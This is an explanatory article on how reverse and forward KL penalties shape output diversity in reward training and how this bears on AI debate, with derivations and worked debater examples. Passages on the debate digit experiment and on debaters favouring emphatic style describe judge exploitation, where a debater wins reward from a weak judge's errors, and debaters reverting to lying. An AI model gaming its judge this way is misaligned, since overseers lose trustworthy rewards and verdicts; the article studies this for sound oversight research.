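# Reverse and Forward KL in Fine-Tuning, and the Variety of Arguments in AI Debate

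## Fine-tuning, KL divergence and debate

Fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned to continue text. In one common form, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Models often write with less variety afterwards. Many researchers explain this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It has two directions, reverse and forward, and the reverse direction has a reputation for narrowing a model's output to a single kind.

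AI debate is a proposed use of reward training in which models argue before a judge whose verdict supplies the reward. The judge may be much less capable than the debaters and relies on their arguments to reach a sound verdict. If reward training narrows the range of what a model writes, it may also narrow the ways a debater argues.

### Reward training and the reference model

A language model builds a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. This distribution is called the *policy* in reinforcement learning. The reward $r$ assigns a number to each answer. It can come from a second model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or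 RLHF), from a language model acting as judge, or, in mathematics and code, from a program that checks the result.

With the prompt left out of the notation, the plain objective is the average reward over the policy's own answers:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)]$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens when the objective contains only reward. If one answer has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives that answer every time, because any probability on another answer lowers the average reward. If several answers tie for the highest reward, all the probability goes to them, and every way of dividing it among them gives the same average. Better exploration or a better reward does not solve the problem. Even if the reward perfectly measured how much readers like a poem, the optimal model would still write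 only one poem. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that one might want only the single best output for a translation or a summary, though even there a full distribution is useful as a record of the model's uncertainty.

*Mode collapse* here means that the policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of output even though others are as good. A policy that stops giving bad answers also loses variety, but that loss isn't a problem and doesn't count as mode collapse.

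The usual remedy is to keep a copy of the model from before reward training, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and to charge the policy for drifting away from it:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that one can estimate the penalty by sampling answers from the policy, scoring the same tokens under both models and subtracting the log-probabilities. If the policy gives an answer probability 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the log-ratio is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ that answer contributes its reward minus about 0.14. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from its starting point for the same gain in reward.

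Lambert lists several recipes from 2026 that drop this term, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In his own group's work on an agent that operates a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set $\beta$ to zero. The sameness of a model's outputs can therefore be attributed to the KL term only if the training run had one.

### The two directions of KL

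For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of texts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right]$$

This is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, since the average runs over samples from $P$ alone. Let $p$ be the *target distribution*, the one that a perfectly optimised policy would equal. Then

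$$\text{reverse KL} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p), \qquad \text{forward KL} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

Reverse KL is an average over outputs sampled from the policy, and it grows when the policy produces outputs to which the target assigns low probability. Forward KL is an average over outputs sampled from the target, and it grows when the policy assigns those outputs low probability.

For example, suppose the target splits evenly between two kinds of answer, A and B, while the policy produces A 99% of the time and B 1%. With natural logarithms, the reverse KL is about 0.64 and the forward KL about 1.61. As the policy's share of B falls to zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL approaches only about 0.69, because a policy that never produces B never samples the answers it is missing.

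Suppose the policy instead writes A and B 45% of the time each and spends the other 10% on gibberish that the target never produces. The forward KL is only about 0.11, while the reverse KL is infinite. Reverse KL penalizes a policy lightly for omitting some of the target's outputs, while forward KL penalizes it lightly for adding outputs the target never produces. This is why reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak of the distribution) and forward KL is called "mass-covering".

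*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook illustration of how reverse and forward KL differ. It fits a Gaussian, with only its centre and width adjustable, to a target with two separate peaks. Reverse KL heavily penalizes putting probability where the target has almost none. A curve wide enough to reach both peaks would put a good deal of probability in the valley between them, so the fit narrows onto one peak and ignores the other. Forward KL heavily penalizes missing a peak, so the curve widens to cover both peaks and the valley between them.

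Neither curve fits the target well, because a single bell curve cannot have two peaks. The two directions of KL produce different fits because some error is unavoidable, and the direction determines which error the fit makes. In a second version of the picture, GX-Chen and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a distribution that can set the probability of each outcome separately. The fit then matches the two-peaked target under both directions, since both divergences are zero there and nowhere else.

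A large language model is much more like the flexible distribution than the bell curve. It can easily give one kind of answer 60% of the time and a quite different kind 40% of the time. Lambert also points out that the mode-seeking intuition assumes a policy with one peak, while language models have many. The bell curve example therefore doesn't show that a language model trained under reverse KL must end up with one kind of output. Reverse KL could still reduce variety in practice, because real training stops short of the optimum and the direction of the KL may influence where it stops.

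A second source of confusion is that KL appears in two places in reward training. The KL penalty measures the distance from the policy to the reference model. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising reward minus this penalty is equivalent to minimising a different reverse KL, from the policy to a target distribution in which the reference model's high-reward answers are more probable. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts, by contrast, minimises a forward KL to the distribution of those texts. In reward training, then, "reverse KL" may refer to either the penalty or the divergence from the target, and an argument about one need not hold for the other. For instance, if the target has a single peak, a policy that matches it perfectly will also have a single peak, whichever direction of KL was minimised.

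### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

Training with rewards requires a person or system that can tell good answers from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses cases where a human judge cannot do this. A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one and reward a robot for it. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, so they reward whatever looks right. The paper proposes training agents to point out flaws to the judge and answer each other's objections until the dispute reaches something the judge can assess.

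In the simplest version of debate, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning. A single network can play both sides, as in the self-play that produced strong Go programs.

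The running example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge learns a fact they probably would not have thought of, and nobody has to list every consideration about every destination. The judge can decide without becoming an expert on travel, as long as they can follow the last argument.

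Debate in this sense is a training method, and once training is over, the agent can answer the question without an opponent. The debates have to provide a reward that favours true answers. For this, Irving and colleagues rely on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, by raising subtle points the other side missed rather than through clever salesmanship.

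The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit fixed in advance. The judge chose the true digit over the false one on 88.9% of images. The players were search algorithms with full access to the judge, so their play was near-optimal, and the experiment did not test whether a trained model could play as well.

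When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits, but the liar's successes in debate clustered on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest player could not counter the lie by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. Optimising the liar's play led it to exploit these weaknesses in the judge repeatedly. This is a small example of *judge exploitation*, in which a player gains reward from the judge's errors instead of from better answers or arguments.

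The proposal also describes how training itself could remove a counterargument. After both agents learn to be honest, they could forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One agent could then return to lying and win for a while. Irving and colleagues suggest that a pool of opponents from different stages of training might break such cycles, though this is not guaranteed.

Much recent work gives the two sides different roles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a *proposer* gives an answer and argues for it, a *critic* responds, and a *judge*, usually a weaker model, decides whether the answer is correct. The critic may agree with the proposer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the critic when the judge rejects the proposer's answer. If six of eight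 sampled verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same policy plays both roles, so every update to the critic also updates the proposer, while the judge stays fixed.

To find out what the critic contributes, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model tries to persuade the judge unopposed. Some older experiments made the consultant defend an assigned answer, even a wrong one, which made consultancy look unnecessarily weak. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant argue for its own answer. They also distinguish debate before a judge from other methods, also called debate, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote.

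### Two distinctions about variety

The *point* of an argument is what it claims, and its *persuasive style* is how it makes the claim. Suppose a proposer offers a program that should sort any list, but the program crashes on an empty one. A critic could make the point that it crashes by tracing the code line by line to the failure, or by declaring emphatically that the program is hopelessly broken and citing an authority on software testing. The critic could also use the line-by-line style to make a different point, such as that the program loses duplicate entries. A debater can therefore find many different flaws while using one style, or use many styles to make the same objection.

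The second distinction is between two kinds of diversity in a model's outputs. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) study how reward training affects output diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. *Within-question diversity* is the variety among several outputs for one question. It is low if ten critiques of the sorting program all mention the empty list. *Across-question diversity* is the variety from one question to the next. It is low if the critic attacks the sorting program, a geometry proof and a household budget each by declaring that the final step does not follow. A critic that always gives the single best objection to each question has low within-question diversity but high across-question diversity.

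This leaves open whether training a debater to win verdicts makes it converge on one style of argument and, if so, whether the judge becomes worse at supervising the stronger model.

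## Which outputs KL-penalised training favours in theory

One can derive exactly which policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Whether its outputs are varied depends on the rewards, the reference model and the penalty's weight β, and much less on the direction of the KL.

In an invented example, a debater can persuade by citing evidence, reasoning step by step, or asserting its answer emphatically. Before reward training, it cites evidence 60% of the time, reasons step by step 30% of the time and uses emphasis 10% of the time. The judge accepts 60% of the arguments in each of the first two styles and 70% of the emphatic ones. The reward for each style is its acceptance rate, so emphasis earns a slightly higher reward.

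### The best policy under a reverse KL penalty

With the penalty written out, the objective is a single average over the policy's own answers:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

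The expression below the fraction bar is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let $Z$ be its sum over all answers, and define

$$G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $G$ into the objective leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, G) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising reward minus the penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to $G$. This KL is zero only when the policy equals $G$, so $G$ is the single best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a distribution that is hard to compute.

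$G$ is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the debater at β = 0.1, the factor is $e^6 \approx 403$ for evidence and logic and $e^7 \approx 1097$ for emphasis. After rescaling, the best policy uses evidence 51% of the time, logic 26% and emphasis 23%. At β = 0.01, it uses emphasis 99.96% of the time.

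A rough comparison of the reward gain with the KL penalty shows why the change is so abrupt. A debater that always used emphasis would raise its average reward from 0.61 to 0.70, a gain of 0.09. Its KL from the reference model would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, far more than the gain, while at β = 0.01 it is only 0.023.

### The formula as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret $G$ as the result of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, which describes the text to expect before any evidence. The exponential factor is the evidence, and $G$ is the posterior. Their appendix shows that this interpretation is exact when the reward $r(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that a text $y$ is inoffensive. With β = 1, the factor $e^{r(y)}$ is that probability, and $G$ is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.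 With β = 0.1, the factor is the tenth power of the probability, as if ten independent readers had all judged the text inoffensive.

The same arithmetic shows that, when β is small, a slight preference of the judge shifts the debater's style as much as overwhelming evidence would. Learning that the judge accepted one argument should raise the estimated chance that it was emphatic only from 10% to 11.5%. Each acceptance multiplies the odds of emphasis over evidence by 7/6. Training at β = 0.1 moves those odds as far as six or seven acceptances in a row would, and training at β = 0.01 moves them as far as about 65 would.

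*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers how to use language models safely as predictors, also describes KL-penalised training as a Bayesian update on the reward, with a strong penalty giving a modest update. The paper cautions that, in practice, explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the policy has drifted a set distance from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian reading does not yet explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the reference model, and that it gives little help in choosing β.

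The theory separates choosing a target distribution from training the policy to reach it. A training run can therefore fail because the target was wrong or because the policy never reached it.

### How concentrated the target is

$Z$ is awkward to compute for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. GX-Chen and colleagues get around it by comparing two answers at a time. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z$:

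$$\log \frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The log-odds between two answers equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the reward difference divided by β. Most of GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusions about variety follow from this relationship.

Suppose first that the reference model gives both answers the same probability. The ratio of their probabilities in the target then depends only on the reward difference, and grows exponentially with it. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A difference of 0.01 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. A judge with a very slight bias towards one style can therefore produce a target in which the other styles have almost no probability.

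Now suppose two answers earn equal rewards, as any two correct answers do when a program marks mathematics or code right or wrong. The second term is zero, so the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 15% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. As β falls, probability shifts from wrong answers to correct ones, until the policy uses the common method 94% of the time and the rare one 6%. The common method is still 15 times as likely as the rare one. If the reference model had favoured the common method 10,000 to one, the target would look collapsed, and lowering β would not help.

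An entropy bonus changes that ratio. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and some training recipes add it to the objective with a weight η. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum with both terms present:

$$G(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)} \, e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

With η equal to β, the ratio of 15 to one shrinks to about 3.9 to one. But the bonus also applies to wrong answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) gives this as a reason to even out the probabilities of the correct answers only.

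When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, one value of β makes the two answers equally likely. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Evidence and emphasis are equally likely at $\beta = 0.1 / \ln 6 \approx 0.056$, where the target is 40% evidence, 20% logic and 40% emphasis. Evidence is the most common style above that value, and emphasis is the most common below it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two good regions. The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the preferred region changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Their remedy, MARA, adjusts the rewards so that all sufficiently good answers tie.

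The tie also shows that lowering β does not always reduce variety. The debater's reference model relies heavily on evidence. As β falls towards 0.056, the policy uses the three styles more evenly than it did before reward training. Emphasis displaces the other two styles only when β falls below that value. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β as determining whether training favours high-reward answers that the reference model rarely gives or lower-reward answers that it gives often.

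*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also derives $G$ but draws the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every action that is possible under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. The probability does stay above zero, but at β = 0.001 the debater would use evidence with a probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-43}$. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all the high-reward answers have high probability. Their stricter standard is more useful for debate, because a judge can't learn from an argument that the debater never makes.

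Being "designed to mode collapse" is not always a flaw, though. A policy that drops a style scoring 0.60 for one scoring 0.70 is correctly optimising the reward. If emphatic arguments really were better, losing the others would be an improvement. But if they score higher because the judge is easily impressed, arguments from evidence are at least as good, and the target is collapsed in the sense that matters here. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it contains only the reward.

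### Replacing the penalty with forward KL

Since reverse KL has the bad reputation, a natural idea is to turn the penalty around:

$$J_{\text{fwd}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The best policy is again possible to find. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot raise the objective. Extra probability on answer $y$ earns $r(y)$ and also eases the penalty, at a rate of $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. The sum of the two must therefore be the same for every answer. Calling that sum $\Lambda$ and solving for the policy gives the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues prove:

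$$G_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the only number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the debater, $\Lambda$ is about 0.732 at β = 0.1 and 0.701 at β = 0.01. The two penalties give these results:

| Penalty | β | Evidence | Stepwise logic | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 60% | 30% | 10% |
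| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 51.2% | 25.6% | 23.2% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 45.6% | 22.8% | 31.6% |
| Reverse KL | 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 5.9% | 3.0% | 91.1% |

At β = 0.01, the forward penalty keeps noticeably more variety. Dropping evidence altogether would make the forward KL infinite but leave the reverse KL finite. As β shrinks, the share of evidence falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty and exponentially under the reverse one. In a batch of 16 arguments, a style with a 5.9% share appears at least once 62% of the time, while one with a 0.03% share almost never appears.

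But the forward penalty doesn't prevent collapse, and at β = 0.1 it moves the policy further towards emphasis than the reverse penalty does. As β is lowered, emphasis matches evidence at 0.08 under the forward penalty, but not until 0.056 under the reverse penalty.

Comparing the two penalties at the same β is also a little unfair, because β means something different in each formula. Evidence and logic earn the same reward, so both penalties keep them at their original ratio of two to one, and only the share of emphasis can vary. A reverse penalty with β ≈ 0.022 therefore gives the same mixture as the forward penalty with β = 0.01. Whenever the reward takes only two values, as with a program that marks answers right or wrong, each penalty can produce every mixture that the other can, but at a different β. With three or more reward levels, the two sets of mixtures differ.

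A forward KL penalty also differs from forward KL matching, in which the policy minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$ to some fixed target $p$. Matching, like supervised fine-tuning, averages over samples from the target alone. The penalised objective averages the reward over the policy's samples and the penalty over the reference model's samples. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, the gradient of the penalised objective (the direction in which training pushes the policy) does not agree with the gradient of the forward KL to any fixed target. For the gradients to agree, the target would have to change whenever the policy did.

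A sufficiently flexible policy trained to match $G$ with forward KL would end up at $G$ itself, which at β = 0.01 is 99.96% emphasis, the same as under reverse KL. Sampling from $G$ directly usually takes too much computation, but GX-Chen and colleagues point out that some methods approximate it by generating many answers, keeping those with high rewards and fine-tuning the model on them.

GX-Chen and colleagues note that some implementations of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, may have applied a penalty closer to forward KL when they were meant to use reverse KL.

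The direction of the KL therefore does not by itself determine whether the best policy is varied. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still call reverse KL mode-seeking and look for a remedy among other f-divergences, a family of measures of difference between distributions that includes both KLs. The choice can matter because, as GX-Chen and colleagues write in the abstract of their conference version, the regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. But a policy can collapse under either direction if its target is concentrated. It can also collapse when its target is varied, if it cannot fit that target or if training leads it somewhere else.

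### When the policy cannot fit the target

The bell curve fitted to two peaks was a case of this kind, and a policy that can learn only one style is a cruder one. The debater's target at β = 0.1 is 51% evidence, 26% logic and 23% emphasis. The reverse KL of a one-style policy is minus the logarithm of the target's share for that style. It is lowest for evidence, at about 0.67, so the policy settles on evidence although nearly half of the target lies elsewhere. Forward KL is infinite for all three one-style policies and would push towards any policy that could mix styles, so the direction of the divergence matters a great deal here.

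A language model can mix styles in its answers to a single question, so this extreme case is unrealistic. A more plausible limit comes from using one set of weights for all questions. The formula for $G$ treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out any effect that learning on one prompt has on another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds such an effect by counting the distinct answers that a model samples during reinforcement learning, both over all questions and over those it has not yet solved. Once the model concentrates on its correct answers to the solved questions, its answers to the unsolved ones become less varied too.

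The optimum gives no reason to expect a loss of variety on questions where every answer the model can find earns zero. The rewards for those answers are equal, so the reference model's proportions should survive. For a debater, the worry would be that a style that wins on one topic spreads to topics where the judge has no preference for it.

### Narrowing while the policy trains

The remaining cause is how a policy learns from its own samples. Training changes how the policy divides probability among equally good answers, even though the plain reward objective gives the same value to every such division.

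*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that diversity can keep falling after a policy has stopped making mistakes. The paper treats planning as finding a route through a network of nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 for an invalid one. It shows that once the policy has ruled out all the invalid moves, its distance from choosing evenly among the valid ones never shrinks on average from one update to the next.

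Suppose the policy gives each of two valid moves a probability of 50%. It samples one, receives a reward of 1, and the update makes that move more likely. If it had sampled the other move, that one would have become more likely instead. The two possible updates cancel on average, but either one leaves the split uneven. The next sample starts from this uneven split and nothing pushes the policy back towards 50%, so over many updates it drifts towards choosing only one of the moves.

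Wang and colleagues saw this in a one-layer language model trained on a random network of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, the model reached and kept 100% accuracy on its training pairs of start and destination, but the number of distinct correct routes in 100 samples fell until the model produced only one route per pair. As the variety disappeared, further training also lowered the model's accuracy on new pairs.

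Their proof assumes that a correct answer always earns its full reward. GRPO works differently, because it subtracts the average reward of the batch. When every answer in the batch is correct, each one scores zero after the subtraction and the policy doesn't move. Before that point, however, GRPO has a bias of its own, which Lochab and colleagues analyse. If a batch contains $K$ answers and some are wrong, all the correct ones receive the same positive score $A^+$. For two correct solutions, the expected change in their log-odds per update is

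$$\eta \, A^+ K \left(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\right)$$

where η is now the size of the training step. The more common solution appears more often in the batch, so it receives more upward pushes and becomes more common still. A solution with a 1% share appears in only about 15% of batches of 16, and one with a 0.1% share in under 2%. When it does not appear, it gets no push at all and loses ground to the solutions that do.

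Lochab and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with three correct outputs and no KL penalty. Even when the correct outputs began equally likely, GRPO converged on one of them at random.

Sampling luck is not strictly necessary for this feedback. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that follows the exact gradient of the average reward in continuous time. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average, then

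$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

When two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains the expected reward. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, so the claim covers only training without one. The equation also implies that the drift weakens as the policy improves, because every $a_i$ is close to zero once nearly all outcomes earn the same reward. The claim that collapse is inevitable is therefore about very long training runs.

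Still, the effect can be strong. In a grid task with four equally rewarded peaks, Sinha and colleagues found that a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one peak, even with an entropy bonus.

A KL penalty to the reference model works against this drift. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a simplified choice between several equally good options and one bad one. Without a penalty, both GRPO and the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE end on a single good option with probability 1, given endless training and small enough steps. With a reverse KL penalty, which people often blame for mode collapse, REINFORCE instead converges to a policy that keeps the good options in their original proportions.

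In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a heavier penalty preserved more routes but lowered accuracy on the training pairs. Their theory also shows that when penalised training settles, each possible move either follows the exponential formula or has a probability of exactly zero. A policy that has completely dropped a good move may therefore never recover it, even though the best policy would include it. Real language models do not reach exactly zero, but training is similarly unlikely to restore a move that is too rare to appear in any batch.

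A KL penalty also does not stop the feedback while training is still under way. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies diversity collapse with the penalty in place. According to Lochab and colleagues' summary of that work, training is biased in which correct answers it selects and reinforces, and these biases enlarge the imbalance already present in the base model. The exact optimum does not change the ratio between equally rewarded answers, so this enlargement must come from the path that training takes.

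That difference suggests a way to identify the cause of a change in a trained debater. In the example, the judge accepts evidence and stepwise logic equally often, and the optimum under either KL penalty keeps evidence twice as common as logic. If the debater switches mostly to emphasis but keeps that two-to-one ratio, the target can explain the change, and one would look at the judge's rewards and β. If evidence comes to outnumber logic by a hundred to one while the judge still accepts both equally often, the target can't be the cause, so it must be what the policy is able to learn or how it was trained.

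## Generation with distributional control and f-divergence policy gradients

In ordinary reward training, designers choose the target distribution only indirectly, through the reward, the reference model and β. Generation with distributional control (GDC), the method of Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, starts from a description of the desired outputs, derives the distribution that fits it, and then trains a policy to match that distribution. The description can include proportions, so a designer can ask for a debater that uses each of three styles a third of the time.

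### Constraints on single outputs and on proportions

A *feature* $\phi_i(y)$ assigns a number to a text $y$, for example 1 if a classifier labels the text as being about sport and 0 if not. For each feature, the user states the average value that it should have over the policy's outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\phi_i(y)] = \bar{\mu}_i$$

Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a model whose texts should all be about sport, with half of them mentioning a female character. The desired averages of these two yes-or-no features are 1 and 0.5. An average of 1 requires every text to have the feature, so the sport requirement constrains each output separately. The requirement about female characters constrains the outputs as a collection, because no single text can meet or break it.

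Many distributions satisfy both requirements. A model that alternated between two fixed sentences about sport, one of them mentioning a woman, would do so perfectly. GDC therefore selects the distribution that meets the constraints and has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the same direction of KL as in the usual penalty. For constraints on proportions, the solution has the form

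$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(y)\Big)$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is a number that makes the corresponding average come out right. If all the constraints apply to single outputs, the target is simpler still. It is the reference model with the failing texts removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

To see why no other distribution does better, note that $\log(p(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ equals $\lambda \cdot \phi(y) - \log Z$. Its average depends only on the averages of the features, so it is the same under every distribution $c$ that meets the constraints. It follows that

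$$\mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term on the right is positive unless $c$ equals $p$, so every alternative lies further from the reference model.

### Asking for one third of each style

For the debater, take one feature per style and ask for an average of one third for each. Each λ is then the logarithm of the desired share divided by the current one:

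| Style | Reference share | Desired share | λ | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 60% | 33.3% | −0.59 | 0.56 |
| Stepwise logic | 30% | 33.3% | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Emphasis | 10% | 33.3% | 1.20 | 3.33 |

Each emphatic argument becomes 3.33 times as likely, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The KL from the reference model is only about 0.24.

A real argument can both cite evidence and proceed step by step. When features overlap like this, one has to fit λ numerically. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large batch of texts from the reference model and give each text the weight $e^{\lambda \cdot \phi(y)}$. They compute the weighted average of every feature, then adjust λ by gradient descent to bring these averages closer to their targets. They use the same batch throughout, because changing λ changes only the weights. They stop when the squared distance between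 the averages and the targets falls below 0.01. This tolerance is loose, since a feature with a target of 50% could end up at just over 40%.

Although an ordinary reward scores one output at a time, it can produce equal thirds once λ has been fitted. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, study the same closest-distribution problem and use $\lambda \cdot \phi(y)$ as a per-output reward alongside a KL term. For the debater, this reward is 1.20 for an emphatic argument and −0.59 for one from evidence. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the best policy uses each style a third of the time. Without the penalty, the best policy always uses emphasis. If the reference shares were 80%, 10% and 10%, the same reward and penalty would lead to 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. The proportions depend on the reward, the penalty and the reference model together,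 so the reward has to be recalculated whenever the reference model changes.

With a single yes-or-no feature, λ is simply 1/β for a reward of 1 or 0. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this to argue that people should state the success rate they want instead of choosing β. If the reference model has the feature with probability $A$ and the desired rate is $\mu$, then

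$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log \frac{1-A}{A}$$

A 90% success rate requires β ≈ 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and β ≈ 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Two training runs with the same β may therefore have quite different targets. For the debater, a reward of 1 for emphasis and β ≈ 0.66 would raise emphasis to one third. Evidence would still be at 44% and logic at 22%, because this reward does not even out the two.

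### The distributional policy gradient

The formula for $p$ makes it easy to compare the probabilities of two texts, but it does not provide a way to sample from $p$. If it did, one could simply fine-tune the policy on those samples. The *distributional policy gradient* (DPG) gets the same gradient from another model $q$ that is easy to sample, by weighting each sample:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

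Here θ denotes the policy's parameters. In Khalifa and colleagues' version, $q$ starts as a copy of the reference model. The algorithm draws a text from $q$, computes its weight, and changes θ in proportion to that weight to make the text more likely. Periodically, it estimates whether the policy is closer in forward KL to the target than $q$ is. If so, the policy replaces $q$, and later rounds draw fewer texts that are unlikely under the target.

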